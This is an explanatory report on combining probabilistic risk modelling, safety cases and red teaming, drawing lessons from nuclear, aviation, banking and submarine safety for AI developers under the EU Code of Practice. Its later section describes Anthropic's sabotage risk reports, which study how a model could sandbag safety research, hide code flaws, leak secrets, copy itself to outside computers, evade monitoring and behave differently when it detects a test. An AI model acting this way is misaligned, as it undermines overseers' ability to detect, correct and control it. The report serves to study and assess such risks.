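Idaho National Laboratory (2026) counts over 20,000 reactor-years of commercial operation worldwide. At the 1990 rates, one would expect between 0.2 and two core melts in that time. There have been at least five: one at Three Mile Island, one at Chernobyl and three at Fukushima in 2011. This isn't a fair test of the estimates for five American plants, since Chernobyl had a very different design and a single tsunami caused all three melts at Fukushima. But Fukushima does show that a calculation that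 treats each reactor separately can underestimate the risk when one event can damage several.

Opinions of the original study have improved. Robert Budnitz, a member of the Lewis group, said 40 years later that it had missed no important accident sequences and that its frequencies were "more or less right". The Union of Concerned Scientists criticised the studies that plant owners produced for the NRC, saying that they left out the danger from used fuel in storage pools and that the NRC had set no minimum standards for the calculations.

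Advisers to the NRC replied in 2000 that ignoring the benefits of PRA would be a disservice to the nation. They also conceded that the critic had to work from summaries, without access to the full PRAs, and said the NRC should give the public easier access to them. Outside critics of an AI developer's risk estimate would have the same difficulty if the developer published only the final number.

### A broken coolant pipe

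The nuclear industry now uses the two kinds of analysis for different tasks. The worst coolant-pipe accident is a good example. In this accident, called a "double-ended guillotine break", a main pipe snaps completely and water pours out of both ends.

| Question | Deterministic analysis | Probabilistic analysis |
| --- | --- | --- |
| What can go wrong? | The pipe breaks, and the worst single failure of a safety system happens at the same time | Pipes break in many sizes, and power cuts, fires and operators' mistakes can also start an accident |
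| How likely is it? | Engineers assume that it happens | Engineers estimate a frequency for each starting event and a probability for each later failure |
| What are the consequences? | Fuel temperature, pressure and radiation dose must stay below fixed limits, even on pessimistic assumptions | Engineers make realistic estimates of damage to the core, releases of radiation and harm to the public |
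| What is the result? | Pass or fail | A frequency of core damage and a list of its main causes |

Suppose a plant has a large break once in a million years and a small leak once in a thousand years, and its cooling fails one time in 100 in either case. Large breaks then cause a core melt once in 100 million years and small leaks once in 100,000 years. A PRA would show that the risk from leaks is a thousand times higher, even though the plant could pass the deterministic test for the large break.

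If the owner had only the PRA, however, it might decide that the equipment for large breaks was a waste of money, based on an estimated frequency of once in a million years that operating experience is too short to confirm. Idaho National Laboratory reports that no commercial reactor has ever had a guillotine break. By the rule of three, 20,000 reactor-years without one give a 95% upper bound of about one in 6,700 per year, 150 times the owner's estimate. The fixed requirement protects the public in case the estimate is wrong.

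That protection is expensive because the guillotine break determines the size of the emergency cooling system and the design of the containment. The NRC once proposed a voluntary compromise under which only breaks up to a certain "transition" size would remain design-basis accidents, meaning accidents the plant must be designed to survive. The transition size depends on break frequencies, which the NRC obtained partly from expert elicitation reflecting what people knew in 2004 and has since been re-evaluating. The NRC withdrew its draft guidance for the compromise in 2016, according to its *Plant-Specific Applicability of Transition Break Size Specified in 10 CFR 50.46a* (2016).

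In 2026 the NRC went further with new licensing rules, which it says give companies more flexibility to design and operate reactors based on risk analyses. But the rules are optional, and the older licensing routes remain (Morgan Lewis, *NRC Launches Fresh Licensing Framework for New Reactors*, 2026).

### Mock attacks on nuclear plants

In an ordinary accident model, equipment fails by chance. If two pumps in separate rooms each fail independently one time in 100, both fail together one time in 10,000. But saboteurs who reach both rooms can disable both pumps whenever they choose.

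A 2005 law requires the Nuclear Regulatory Commission to hold mock attacks at American nuclear plants at least once every three years. A trained team plays the saboteurs and tries to reach a "target set", a combination of equipment whose loss would probably damage the core. Target sets closely resemble the minimal cut sets of a fault tree, so the team can use the plant's risk model to choose its targets. The exercise then tests whether the guards can stop them.

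The plant knows in advance when the test attack will take place, and the attackers' numbers and weapons can't exceed those in a threat defined by the government. A successful defence is therefore weak evidence that the plant could repel a surprise attack by a stronger group, and the same caution applies to red-team results for AI.

### Aircraft and banks

Aircraft designers must also meet both deterministic and probabilistic requirements. An airliner must be able to climb safely if an engine fails at the most critical point of take-off. Touzet and colleagues use this as their example of a deterministic rule, because it applies however rarely engines fail. American and European certification guidance also sets a probabilistic target for catastrophic failures of about one in a billion per flight hour. Under the rules, no single failure may cause a catastrophe, whatever its probability.

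The target of one failure in a billion hours isn't enough alone, because an engineer could easily miss a small dependence between components that makes a system fall short of it. If two flight computers each fail once in 100,000 hours and their failures are independent, both fail in the same hour once in ten billion hours, ten times better than the target. But if one in 1,000 of each computer's failures comes from a software fault they share, both fail once in about 100 million hours, ten times worse than the target.

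Since the late 1990s, international aviation has also moved towards "safety management systems", in which companies look for hazards themselves and rate their likelihood and severity. Regulators had found that complying with design rules didn't prevent accidents in which people, procedures and technology interacted badly.

Banks rely mainly on probabilities. Their best-known measure is Value-at-Risk (VaR). A one-day 95% VaR of $1 million means that on 95% of days the bank should lose no more than $1 million. It gives no information about the other 5%. Here are two invented banks with that same VaR:

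| | First bank | Second bank |
| --- | --- | --- |
| One-day 95% VaR | $1 million | $1 million |
| Losses on the five worst days in 100 | $1.2 million each | $1.1 million on four days, $100 million on one |
| Average loss on those days | $1.2 million | About $21 million |

The average in the last row is called Conditional VaR, and it shows the difference if the bank has estimated its worst days correctly. Regulators don't want to depend on that estimate, so they also set stress tests. They specify a severe recession or market crash and check whether the bank would survive it, without needing to know how likely it is. But a bank can prepare for the regulator's crisis and still fail in a different one.

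Touzet and colleagues state that risk modelling has been shown to reduce risk in finance and insurance. The 2007–2008 financial crisis is a reason for caution about that claim, because banks already used value-at-risk (VaR) models widely and many lost far more than their models had suggested. Regulators gave stress tests a much larger role afterwards.

### NASA's risk-informed safety case

In all these industries, the deterministic and probabilistic results can stay in separate documents. NASA's *System Safety Handbook* (2011) goes further and describes a "risk-informed safety case". This is the closest precedent for proposals to use risk models as evidence in AI safety cases. It was also a change for NASA, which had adopted fault trees in the 1960s and then backed away from them because the numbers were so uncertain.

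The argument's main claim is that a spacecraft is adequately safe. This means that it meets a minimum tolerable level of safety and is as safe as reasonably practicable, a standard close to the British ALARP principle. PRA provides evidence for both. For the first, engineers compare the estimated chance of losing the crew with a limit. For the second, they recalculate that chance for alternative designs and compare the gain in safety with the cost.

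The safety case must also support the PRA itself, with reasons to believe that the engineers looked for hazards thoroughly, that the model matches the spacecraft as built, and that the project will maintain the conditions the model assumes.

A design that the PRA puts at one in 300 would meet the limit of one in 270 that NASA used for commercial flights to the International Space Station. But if failures that the engineers didn't think of add 50% to the risk, the true figure is one in 200 and the design fails. NASA's later guidance therefore recommends leaving a margin for unknown and underappreciated risks. The size of that margin is a judgement, though NASA can at least compare the estimates for earlier spacecraft with their flight records.

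The fictional developer could copy this structure. Its top claim would have one branch comparing the estimated chance of a week-long shutdown with a limit, and another comparing safeguards. The developer would have much less evidence for choosing the margin than NASA has. The NASA precedent shows that the two methods fit together logically, but not that combining them made spacecraft safer.

### Submarines certified without probabilities

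The US Navy set up its SUBSAFE programme after the submarine *Thresher* sank in 1963 with 129 people on board. Under SUBSAFE, the Navy refuses to certify anything on the basis of a probability, and it hasn't lost a SUBSAFE-certified submarine since the programme began.

The programme aims only to ensure that the hull stays watertight and that the submarine can recover from flooding. According to Touzet and colleagues, certification depends on "objective quality evidence", meaning statements based on observations, measurements or tests that can be verified. An inspector can check the strength of a weld or trace a valve back to the batch of metal it came from. Probabilistic assessments don't count, because nobody can check a one in a million chance of sinking in the same way. The Navy also gives responsibility for design, for materials, and for construction and testing to separate groups, so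 that each can check the others.

Engineers still use fault trees and event trees to work out how a submarine could be lost, but they leave out the probabilities. Touzet and colleagues found one exception, for new technology without a history of verified evidence. Researchers studying fires in lithium-ion batteries estimated probabilities to guide changes to the design.

This is a serious counterexample to the idea that a safety programme needs PRA. It is a weaker argument for keeping probabilities out of AI assessment, because the Navy can directly measure whether a hull is sound, and AI is more like the new batteries than the hull. A developer can verify that a filter is switched on or that staff answered an alarm within ten minutes, but it has no measurement of a model's behaviour as conclusive as a pressure test of a hull.

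### The Nimrod safety case

In September 2006, a British Nimrod surveillance aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan shortly after refuelling in mid-air, and all 14 people on board died. The lawyer Charles Haddon-Cave concluded in his 2009 review of the loss that fuel had probably escaped and touched a very hot air duct. The duct and the fuel had been dangerously close for decades.

BAE Systems had prepared a safety case for the aircraft a few years earlier for the Ministry of Defence, with QinetiQ as an independent adviser. The safety case was meant to find this kind of hazard. Haddon-Cave found that it contained serious errors and that BAE Systems had left about 40% of the hazards "open" and another 30% "unclassified". A hot-air duct had also burst on another Nimrod in 2004, which should have been a warning.

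He blamed the failure largely on a general assumption that the Nimrod was safe anyway because it had flown for 30 years. People treated the safety case as paperwork to confirm what they already believed. The independent adviser did not prevent this, so adding a reviewer does not guarantee that a safety case will be done properly.

A fault tree for a fire would have had to include a source of fuel and a source of heat, which might have led someone to check where the two met. But the safety case already included a search for hazards, and people who believed the aircraft was safe might have completed a fault tree as carelessly as they did that search. The Navy is a better comparison because it made certification depend on evidence that somebody else could check. Under such a rule, a safety case with 40% of its hazards still open could not have passed.

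### When the adversary adapts

Probabilistic assessment has also had a notable failure in bioterrorism. In 2006 the US Department of Homeland Security ranked 28 biological agents by risk, using a 17-step event tree. The steps included the terrorists' choice of agent and target, and experts assigned probabilities to those choices. In 2008 a committee of the US National Research Council recommended that the department correct serious deficiencies in the assessment before basing decisions on it.

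One of the main problems was that terrorists choose what to do in response to what defenders do. A valve has no such choice. Suppose, with invented figures, that an attack with agent A would kill 1,000 people and an attack with agent B would kill 600, and that experts expect terrorists to choose A 80% of the time. A vaccine would cut the deaths from A to 100:

| | Share of attacks using A | Expected deaths per attack |
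| --- | --- | --- |
| No vaccine | 80% | 920 |
| Vaccine, fixed probabilities | 80% | 200 |
| Vaccine, terrorists switch to B | 0% | 600 |

According to the fixed event tree, the vaccine saves 720 lives per attack, but the true number is 320. A government that trusted the tree might spend its whole budget on defending against agent A.

The fictional developer's fault tree has the same flaw. It showed that halving the success rate of deceptive emails would reduce the risk by 30%, but criminals who find that emails no longer work may look for software flaws instead. (The Treasury's terrorism insurance exercise avoids the problem by asking insurers only how large a loss would be.)

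The committee wanted models to treat the attacker as an intelligent opponent who chooses the best option available. This corrects one error but can introduce another, because real attackers don't always know which option is best, and analysts have to guess at their aims. Red teaming can help, because if testers attack again after each new safeguard, the developer can see which route they try next and how much harder it is than the last one.

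### Did the combination make these industries safer?

Touzet and colleagues compare nuclear power, aviation, cybersecurity, finance and submarines. They observe that all five mix deterministic and probabilistic elements, and conclude that AI should too. They say risk modelling partly explains why industries such as nuclear power and aviation have become safer, but even this modest claim is hard to prove from the trend in accidents.

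PRA's effect on safety is hard to isolate because too much else changed at the same time. In nuclear power, a fire at the Browns Ferry plant in 1975 damaged more than 1,600 electrical cables and led to an overhaul of the rules on fire protection. After Three Mile Island, plants made many changes to their equipment and procedures, and every year of operation gave engineers more data. No comparable group of American plants made these changes without PRA. The 1990 studies estimated lower risks than WASH-1400 had, but better data can lower an estimate even if the plant has not become safer.

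The comparison also uses the word "mix" loosely, to cover both finance, where probabilities dominate, and SUBSAFE, which excludes them from certification. If both count as support for a mix, the comparison offers little guidance on how much of each method AI needs. The industries were also chosen because they are mature and have well-developed risk management, so a failed combination would be less likely to appear in the sample.

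Individual findings are better evidence because one can trace the connection from the analysis to the repair. WASH-1400 identified the loss of all electrical power as an important route to a meltdown, and the NRC eventually adopted a rule about it in 1988. In 1985 the NRC credited PRAs with finding weaknesses specific to particular plants, which the owners could fix with cheap changes to procedures and minor changes to design. Such cases support using PRA to find weaknesses that fixed tests miss, but they don't show that its absolute risk estimates are accurate.

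### Where AI differs

Nuclear engineers had never seen a large commercial reactor melt down when they wrote WASH-1400, so AI isn't the only field to lack past disasters to study. They estimated the probability of a meltdown from failures of pumps, valves and switches, which are common enough to count. AI developers can count some failures this way, such as how often a monitor misses a test attack, but they have no comparable parts list for the model itself. Touzet and colleagues describe AI models as "grown" rather than designed, because training adjusts billions of internal values that no engineer specified, and nobody can yet test those values as separate components.

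AI also changes faster than nuclear reactors do. Rasmussen's team spent three years studying two reactors, and its findings were still relevant to reactors operating four years after publication. If a study of an AI model took three years, most people would have stopped using the model by the time the study was finished.

Tests are also less reliable for AI than for hardware such as pumps, because a model may behave differently when it detects a test. This undermines "objective quality evidence" as much as it undermines PRA, since both rely on the system behaving in use as it did under test.

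Touzet and colleagues argue that some harms are so severe that their probability must be zero, and that regulators should demand deterministic proof of safety against them. They admit that nobody can provide this for current AI. General-purpose models have too many possible behaviours for anyone to list every design-basis accident, and they can find ways around safety rules. Touzet and colleagues therefore call for research into AI systems whose safety can be proved mathematically. Even in nuclear power, though, passing deterministic tests has never made the probability of a meltdown zero, and Three Mile Island had passed them before its meltdown.

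A more modest deterministic test of the system around the model is possible now. The fictional developer could assume that its monitoring has failed completely and that the model does whatever criminals ask, then check whether staff can cut off all access within an hour. The test doesn't require anyone to understand the model's internals or estimate how likely the situation is. It would not cover a stolen copy of the model running on other people's computers.

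## Which decisions call for several methods, according to reviews and rules

In the five industries that Touzet and colleagues compared, regulators often make risk modelling compulsory and international bodies set standards for it, but AI has mostly reviews and voluntary commitments so far. Bengio and colleagues offer their lists of methods only as examples. They warn that not every method will suit every developer, and they make no policy recommendations.

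The European Union has gone further with the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025), which has a chapter on safety and security for companies that develop the most advanced models. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, called it the clearest statement yet of how the EU expects these companies to test and secure their models. In a statement in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *AI Act Documents*, the independent experts who led the drafting describe the Code as a voluntary way to comply with part of the EU's AI Act. Companies that don't sign must still meet the Act's obligations. Bengio and colleagues still described the Code as voluntary in February 2026. They list more than two dozen signatories as of December 2025, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, but not Meta.

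### What the European Code requires

Signatories must assess "systemic" risks, which are roughly those that could harm people on a large scale. They have to follow certain steps but make many of the choices within each step themselves:

| Step | What signatories must do | What they decide |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Scenarios | Develop scenarios for every systemic risk they identify | How many, and in how much detail |
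| Model evaluations | Use state-of-the-art tests, including open-ended ones that look for unexpected behaviour | Which tests (red teaming, benchmarks and uplift studies are among the examples) |
| Risk modelling | Build on the scenarios, using state-of-the-art methods | Which methods |
| Risk estimates | Estimate the probability and severity of harm | Whether to use numbers or words |
| Acceptance | Compare the risks with stated criteria and include a safety margin | Where to set the criteria, and how large a margin to use |

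The scenarios feed into the risk models, so this is scenario building rather than scenario planning. The closest requirement to scenario planning is that signatories estimate when they will have a model that exceeds the highest risk tier any of their models has reached. They can give a range of dates, but they don't have to describe contrasting futures.

The Code accepts estimates expressed in words, such as a score of "moderate", which can hide large changes in risk. The fictional developer could rate the risk of a week-long shutdown "moderate" both before and after it restricts access to vetted firms, and readers wouldn't see that the estimate had fallen tenfold. Ziosi and colleagues note the lack of specific guidance on how to make estimates useful for decisions without hiding the uncertainty.

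### What to test

The usual recommendation for this decision is to combine risk modelling with capability evaluations and red teaming. The Code requires the design of the tests to draw on information from outside the model, such as incident records, forecasts and expert interviews. An encyclopedia article, *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, adds that the design should also draw on insights from risk modelling.

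Touzet and colleagues want developers to look for the bottlenecks that contribute most to the risk, mainly because nobody can test everything. In the fictional developer's fault tree, the bottleneck is the monitoring, because every route to a shutdown requires it to fail. Three weeks of attacking the monitoring would therefore probably be more useful than three weeks of asking the model for ransomware.

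Ziosi and colleagues give another reason for using several methods. They find that companies' safety policies focus more on what a model can do than on how people get access to it and which tools they connect to it. A risk model has to include those conditions, which a benchmark doesn't cover.

But if the risk model determined every test, the red team would only examine dangers that somebody had already thought of. The requirement for open-ended testing reduces this problem. Signatories must also involve independent external evaluators unless, according to the encyclopedia article, they can show that the model is similarly safe to one that already complies, or they can't find a qualified evaluator.

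### Whether to release

Signatories may release a model only if they judge its systemic risks acceptable. They must give the AI Office, the Commission's supervisory body for these models, a detailed justification that includes the safety margins, the foreseeable conditions under which the justification would fail, and how they made the decision. The justification must draw on the test results and risk estimates, and it closely resembles a safety case with its defeaters.

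Ziosi and colleagues are less sure that safety cases suit this decision. Engineers developed safety cases for mature technology, and the method becomes less valuable when risks are numerous, poorly defined or hard to model. Guidance on how to use risk analysis in a safety case is also underdeveloped. Ziosi and colleagues therefore leave open when a safety case is an appropriate way to justify a release.

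Both a safety case and a risk estimate need a standard for what counts as safe enough. Ziosi and colleagues report that British nuclear regulation classes a risk of death above one in 10,000 per plant per year as "unacceptable" and one below one in a million as "broadly acceptable". AI developers mostly use capability thresholds instead, meaning levels of performance that trigger particular safeguards. Like capability scores, these thresholds often don't account for attackers, which makes it harder to justify a given safeguard.

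In 2024, Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung proposed that a company first decide how much risk is too much, then use that limit to help set its capability thresholds. The company would make everyday decisions mainly by the capability thresholds, because risk estimates are still unreliable.

Suppose the fictional developer accepts at most a one in 1,000 chance of a week-long shutdown in the first year. Its event tree multiplies the capability factor by 0.1 for misuse and 0.02 for harm, so the capability factor can be at most 0.5. If its experts think a model reaches that point when it solves 70% of the hacking exercises, 70% becomes the capability threshold. The threshold depends on the other factors, though:

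| Situation | Misuse factor | Highest acceptable capability factor |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Public release, as estimated | 0.1 | 0.5 |
| Public release, with misuse twice as likely | 0.2 | 0.25 |
| Release to vetted security firms only | 0.01 | No limit |

In the last row, the risk is only 0.0002 even if the model certainly has the skill. A developer that copied the 70% into its policy without the calculation could be too strict with vetted firms, and too lenient with the public once criminals became more interested.

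The Code takes a similar approach. Signatories must define their risk tiers by capabilities and may add risk estimates. At least one tier must be above the one the model has reached, so that there is always a next threshold to watch for. Ziosi and colleagues also cite later research, including work by SaferAI and by Wisakanto and colleagues, that ties capability thresholds to modelled scenarios. According to Bengio and colleagues, developers' safety policies still typically lack explicit numerical limits on risk.

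Without an absolute limit on risk, developers often compare a new model with existing ones. Ziosi and colleagues warn that this can produce a "boiling frog" effect. If every release adds 10% to the risk of the one before, each increase looks small, but the risk more than doubles after eight releases.

### Who should set the limit

Bengio and colleagues report that there is no established way to validate a developer's decision that a risk is acceptable before release. Touzet and colleagues suggest a process in which regulators would require developers to model the risks, independent experts would audit the risk models, and regulators would compare the results with limits set in advance before certifying a system for deployment. Touzet and colleagues call this "one coherent option" and leave the choice of institutions to policymakers.

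This proposal is appealing because the company that profits from a release would no longer decide how much risk the public should accept. Under the Code, signatories set their own criteria and don't need prior approval. They normally give the AI Office their report by the time the model goes on sale, but in some cases can deliver the full version up to 15 business days later.

But a regulator would also have to decide, before seeing any results, how to compare an uncertain estimate with a fixed limit. The fictional developer's range for a shutdown was 0.00003 to about 0.02, and the limit of 0.001 was well inside that range. The model might pass if the rule applied to the best estimate, but fail if the developer had to be 95% sure of staying below the limit.

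### How strong safeguards must be

A developer needs red teaming to find out how its safeguards fail and a risk estimate to decide whether the remaining danger is acceptable. Under the Code, safeguards must withstand adversaries, such as people who jailbreak the model or retrain it to remove its restrictions. Signatories also have to compare the model's risk when safeguards are in place with its risk when testers bring out everything it can do.

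The safety margin has to allow for improvements to the model after the assessment, for tests that understate its abilities and for people who get around the safeguards. Ziosi and colleagues find that developers often leave out such margins.

The fictional developer estimates that its monitoring fails one time in five, which puts the risk of a shutdown exactly at the limit of one in 1,000. To add a margin for tricks its red team missed, it could assume that monitoring fails two times in five. That would double the estimated risk to one in 500, and the developer would have to halve another factor, perhaps by checking customers' identities, before it could release the model. The Code has no formula for choosing between two times in five and, say, three times in ten, so the developer could pick the margin that requires the least work.

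Bengio and colleagues describe "defence in depth", in which several independent safeguards compensate for one another's flaws. A red team can check whether the safeguards are independent by looking for one trick that defeats them all.

### When to reassess

After release, signatories need monitoring, repeated tests and a review of the original justification. Under the Code, they run lighter tests at trigger points they choose, such as a certain amount of training or access to a new tool. They must repeat the full assessment if they have reason to think the justification no longer holds. Examples include a serious incident or near miss with their own or a similar model, a change in how people use the model, and better testing methods that cast doubt on the old results. For their most capable models, they must also update the report every six months unless, for instance, the model hasn't changed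 or a more capable one will replace it within a month.

Signatories could use scenario planning to identify the foreseeable conditions they have to list, though the Code doesn't require them to. Scenario planning can also supply indicators for a dynamic safety case.

Reassessment also depends on learning what happened. Ziosi and colleagues point out that information on where and how people use AI models is still limited, and researchers often have to piece it together from voluntary reports and surveys. A developer that can't see how customers use its model won't know when that use has changed.

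### Where the gain should be largest

The case for combining methods is strongest in theory for severe harms that have never happened, because accident records can't reveal them. The Code contains a precautionary principle for risks that the available data can't fully describe, and an instruction for signatories to consider where current trends in AI might lead. But Ziosi and colleagues say that researchers haven't sufficiently explored how to use expert elicitation for such AI risks, or what its limits are. Combining methods is therefore more likely to identify more dangers than to produce reliable probabilities.

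The benefit of combining methods is easier to see for deliberate misuse, because capability evaluations, red teaming and risk modelling each inform a different step in the pathway to harm. Developers can also check parts of the result against the attackers they catch, which they can't do for an unprecedented catastrophe.

A developer that has to compare its model with a risk threshold needs a risk estimate, since neither a list of successful attacks nor a written argument is in the same units as the threshold. It also needs an argument for why the estimate is complete. Suppose ten independent pathways each have a one in 1,000 chance of causing a shutdown, which is within the limit. The chance of at least one shutdown is about one in 100. Signatories of the Code must judge the overall risk as well as each separate risk, but they choose how to add the risks up. Ziosi and colleagues found little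 research on whether the usual methods of adding up risks work for AI, where the risks might include both financial losses and discrimination.

### Recommendations and evidence

None of these recommendations is based on a trial showing that combining methods led to better decisions. Touzet and colleagues base their argument on other industries, and the Code's drafters acknowledge that finding the most effective methods is "an evolving challenge". Bengio and colleagues conclude that evidence on how well AI risk management works in practice remains limited, and that it is too early to assess the new legal requirements in detail. They also cite a study that found companies had kept earlier voluntary commitments unevenly.

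The sources are less independent than they may appear, because some of the same people worked on more than one of them. Yoshua Bengio chaired one of the groups that drafted the Code, and Marta Ziosi and Markus Anderljung were vice-chairs. Henry Papadatos helped write both Touzet and colleagues' paper and Ziosi and colleagues' review. This overlap is natural in a small field, but it makes the sources' agreement better evidence of what one group of specialists thinks is sensible than of whether the advice works.

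The Code could eventually produce better evidence, because the AI Office could compare serious incidents with the companies' earlier estimates. Signatories must submit an initial report on a serious incident within two to 15 days, depending on the harm, and later explain its causes. Outsiders would find the comparison harder, because companies publish only summaries of their risk reports, and only where that is necessary to assess or reduce the risks.

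### What combining methods costs

The first difficulty is the expert time required. SaferAI's researchers needed eight weeks to estimate one scenario with human experts. At that pace, a team working on one scenario at a time would finish three between six-monthly reports. The Code reduces the work somewhat by allowing signatories to reuse earlier assessments that are still appropriate and smaller companies to submit less detailed reports.

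Delaying a release can cost a company more than paying the experts. Bengio and colleagues warn that a company that postpones a release for more testing may lose customers to a less cautious rival, while much of the harm from a hasty release falls on other people. A rule that applied to every developer would remove the rival's advantage, which a voluntary code can't do.

A numerical limit also tempts people to choose estimates that meet it. With the other factors unchanged, a misuse factor of 0.09 puts the fictional developer's risk at 0.0009, below the limit, and a factor of 0.11 puts it at 0.0011, above it. The developer's own range for that factor was 0.03 to 0.3, so nobody could prove that 0.09 was wrong. The developer could also split one pathway into two so that each half passes separately. An auditor might catch the split but would struggle to challenge the choice of 0.09. One remedy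 is to collect the estimates from experts who don't know which answer would allow the release.

Finally, the methods may disagree. Suppose the fictional developer's risk estimate is below the limit, but a week before release the red team finds a new way past the monitoring. Under the arrangement that the European Commission's Code treats as sufficient, the executives who run research or products manage the risk, another executive who runs neither oversees the risk assessments, and a board committee supervises them all. This makes clear who should take part in the decision, but not whether the estimate or the red team's finding should prevail.

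When methods disagree, the cautious response is to hold the release until someone can explain why. But if any bad result can block a release and developers choose their own methods, a developer in a hurry would have a reason to use as few methods as the rules allow.

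## What AI developers did in 2025 and 2026, and what incidents showed

The European Code leaves most choices of method to developers, so their documents are the best guide to what they do. The companies wrote nearly all of these documents about their own products and had an interest in the result, although outsiders reviewed a few.

### Anthropic's pilot report

In its *Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, Anthropic (2025) asked whether its model Claude Opus 4 might, through its own actions, help cause a later catastrophe. The report did not cover harm from people misusing the model. According to *Lessons Learned from the First Misalignment Safety Case* (Bowman, 2025), the work took six months and required information from hundreds of people.

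The report combines a safety case with a list of risk pathways. The safety case rests on the claims that Opus 4 is unreliable at complex tasks that take more than tens of minutes, can't reliably hide what it is doing on such tasks, and is unlikely to have dangerous goals that persist from one conversation to the next. For each claim, Anthropic considers whether the model could have faked the evidence, which is a defeater, though the report doesn't call it that.

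Anthropic then goes through nine pathways. For each, it judges how often the model would have to misbehave, how difficult the hardest step would be, and how much reassurance each mitigating factor gives. Four of the nine show the pattern:

| Pathway | Harmful actions needed | Reassurance from lack of harmful goals | Reassurance from monitoring |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Doing deliberately poor work on safety research | Frequent, simple | Strong | Weak |
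| Hiding flaws in code for later models to exploit | Rare, complex | Moderate | Moderate |
| Leaking company secrets | Rare, simple | Moderate | Weak |
| Copying itself to an outside computer and running there | Rare, complex | Moderate | Strong |

How often a model acts harmfully matters because one detected attempt could lead staff to restrict it. If monitoring catches only 10% of attempts, a model that needs 20 separate harmful actions would complete them all unnoticed about 12% of the time, while a model that needs only one would succeed unnoticed 90% of the time. Anthropic therefore considers leaks the pathway it is least able to rule out, and the one furthest from direct catastrophe.

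To test for leaks, Anthropic ran the model ten times in each of 11 invented scenarios in which it found evidence of serious wrongdoing at an AI company. The model leaked nothing. If all 110 runs were independent, the 95% upper bound on the leak rate would be 2.7%. If the ten runs of each scenario always had the same result, there would be 11 independent results and the bound would be 24%. Anthropic says its methods are far from ruling out rare behaviour that needs only a single conversation, so its "moderate" rating seems fair.

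Anthropic concluded that the overall risk is "very low but not negligible". It didn't give a probability because it didn't think anyone understood the pathways well enough for its staff to agree on one.

The report also lists circumstances that would undermine it, such as widespread use of a newly trained model that nobody has audited. On this basis, Anthropic decided that the report covered Claude Opus 4.1 but not Sonnet 4.5 or Haiku 4.5, which had shown signs of recognising when they were being tested. Deciding coverage this way comes close to using a dynamic safety case.

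METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, received redacted and unredacted drafts of Anthropic's pilot sabotage risk report, according to its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025). Because no decision depended on the pilot under Anthropic's policy at the time, it was a trial of the format and couldn't show whether an unfavourable conclusion would have stopped a release.

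### Regular Risk Reports

Anthropic began requiring such reports in February 2026. The July version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) requires the company to publish a Risk Report every three to six months. The company must estimate the risk that remains from each threat after safeguards, assess the overall risk and explain why the benefits justify it, but it doesn't have to give any numbers. It must also report where its safeguards departed from what it had previously described.

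Anthropic's policy sets capability thresholds, but recommends that developers who reach one make "a strong argument" for safety instead of passing a specified test. Anthropic says it can't yet specify which evaluations will determine whether a model has crossed a threshold. It concedes that developers may have very different ideas of a good argument, and that the best judges would be third parties with authority over all developers.

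For now, Anthropic's chief executive and a "responsible scaling officer" decide whether a Risk Report is adequate. The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an oversight body, must also approve it if the case for going ahead relies heavily on competitors' models being equally dangerous. Outside review is compulsory only if the report both covers a model that could automate AI research and has significant redactions. The trust can request a review in other cases, but thezvi pointed out in *Anthropic Risk Report* that it hadn't done so for the August 2026 report.

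GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* defends the new policy, arguing that it is better for a company to admit its constraints than to keep commitments it won't follow. GovAI thinks whether the change does any good depends on how Anthropic carries it out and how other companies react.

Outside reviewers have already found a point to correct in a developer's risk report. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), the first in the series, covered automated research among other threats. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* noted that most of Anthropic's tests of autonomy had "saturated", meaning that models now score too high for the tests to tell them apart. Anthropic had also surveyed its staff about the model, and METR asked it to make clear that one respondent had never directly answered a question about whether the model might soon replace a researcher. The correction is small,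 but staff opinions matter more when the tests are no longer informative.

In another correction, three days after publishing its *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) on the model Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic clarified that its red team had attacked one key component of the monitoring system, not the whole system. A reader who had put the original result into a fault tree would have applied it to the whole system instead of that component.

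### What "very low" leaves out

Anthropic's verdicts on misaligned behaviour are easy to line up:

| What Anthropic rated | When | Rating |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Opus 4 | 2025 | Very low but not negligible |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | Very low but not negligible |
| Claude Fable 5, as restated in the system card for Opus 5 | July 2026 | Very low |
| Misalignment in high-stakes settings, in the second Risk Report | August 2026 | Low |

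The second row comes from Anthropic's *Sabotage Risk Report* and the third from Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), a document released with a model. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports the change in August.

The ratings show that the risk went up between February and August, but not whether it doubled or rose a hundredfold, or over what period Anthropic was judging it. The words can also mean different things to different people, as "fair chance" did before the Bay of Pigs invasion. One reader of the pilot report could take "very low" to mean one in 100,000 and another could take it to mean one in 1,000, without either noticing that they disagreed.

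A rating also doesn't show how strong the evidence behind it is. In August 2026, Anthropic kept its rating for automated research at "low", but with noticeably less confidence because its best tests had saturated, according to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a post on the personal blog ai.rud.is.

Describing the risk in words makes some sense when staff can't agree on a probability, because printing a single number would make the estimate look more certain than it is. But Anthropic could publish the range of estimates instead. If ten staff members gave estimates from one in a million to one in 500, readers would learn how large the risk might be and how uncertain it was.

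*Making sense of the misalignment risk model* describes the August report's misalignment argument as formalised, and the parts on automated research and on chemical and biological weapons as less so. A formal structure lets a critic see which step a new finding affects, even before anyone assigns numbers.

Developers can also carry a rating over from one model to the next. Anthropic wrote no new Risk Report for Claude Opus 4.8 because the model was no more capable than Mythos Preview. *Construct validity of Claude Opus 4.8's system card*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, argues that some of the card's reassurances go further than its evidence supports. It points to the model's awareness of tests and to Anthropic's use of very similar models as judges, which share its blind spots. Anthropic also reported in the card that Opus 4.8 had become easier to attack when operating a computer. A model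 can be riskier than its predecessor without being more capable, so capability alone is a poor reason to carry over a rating.

### Capability thresholds at OpenAI and Google DeepMind

OpenAI's main policy also starts from capabilities. Under *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), a model reaches the "High" level if it could amplify existing routes to severe harm, and "Critical" if it could create unprecedented ones. High models need sufficient safeguards before release, and Critical models also need them during development.

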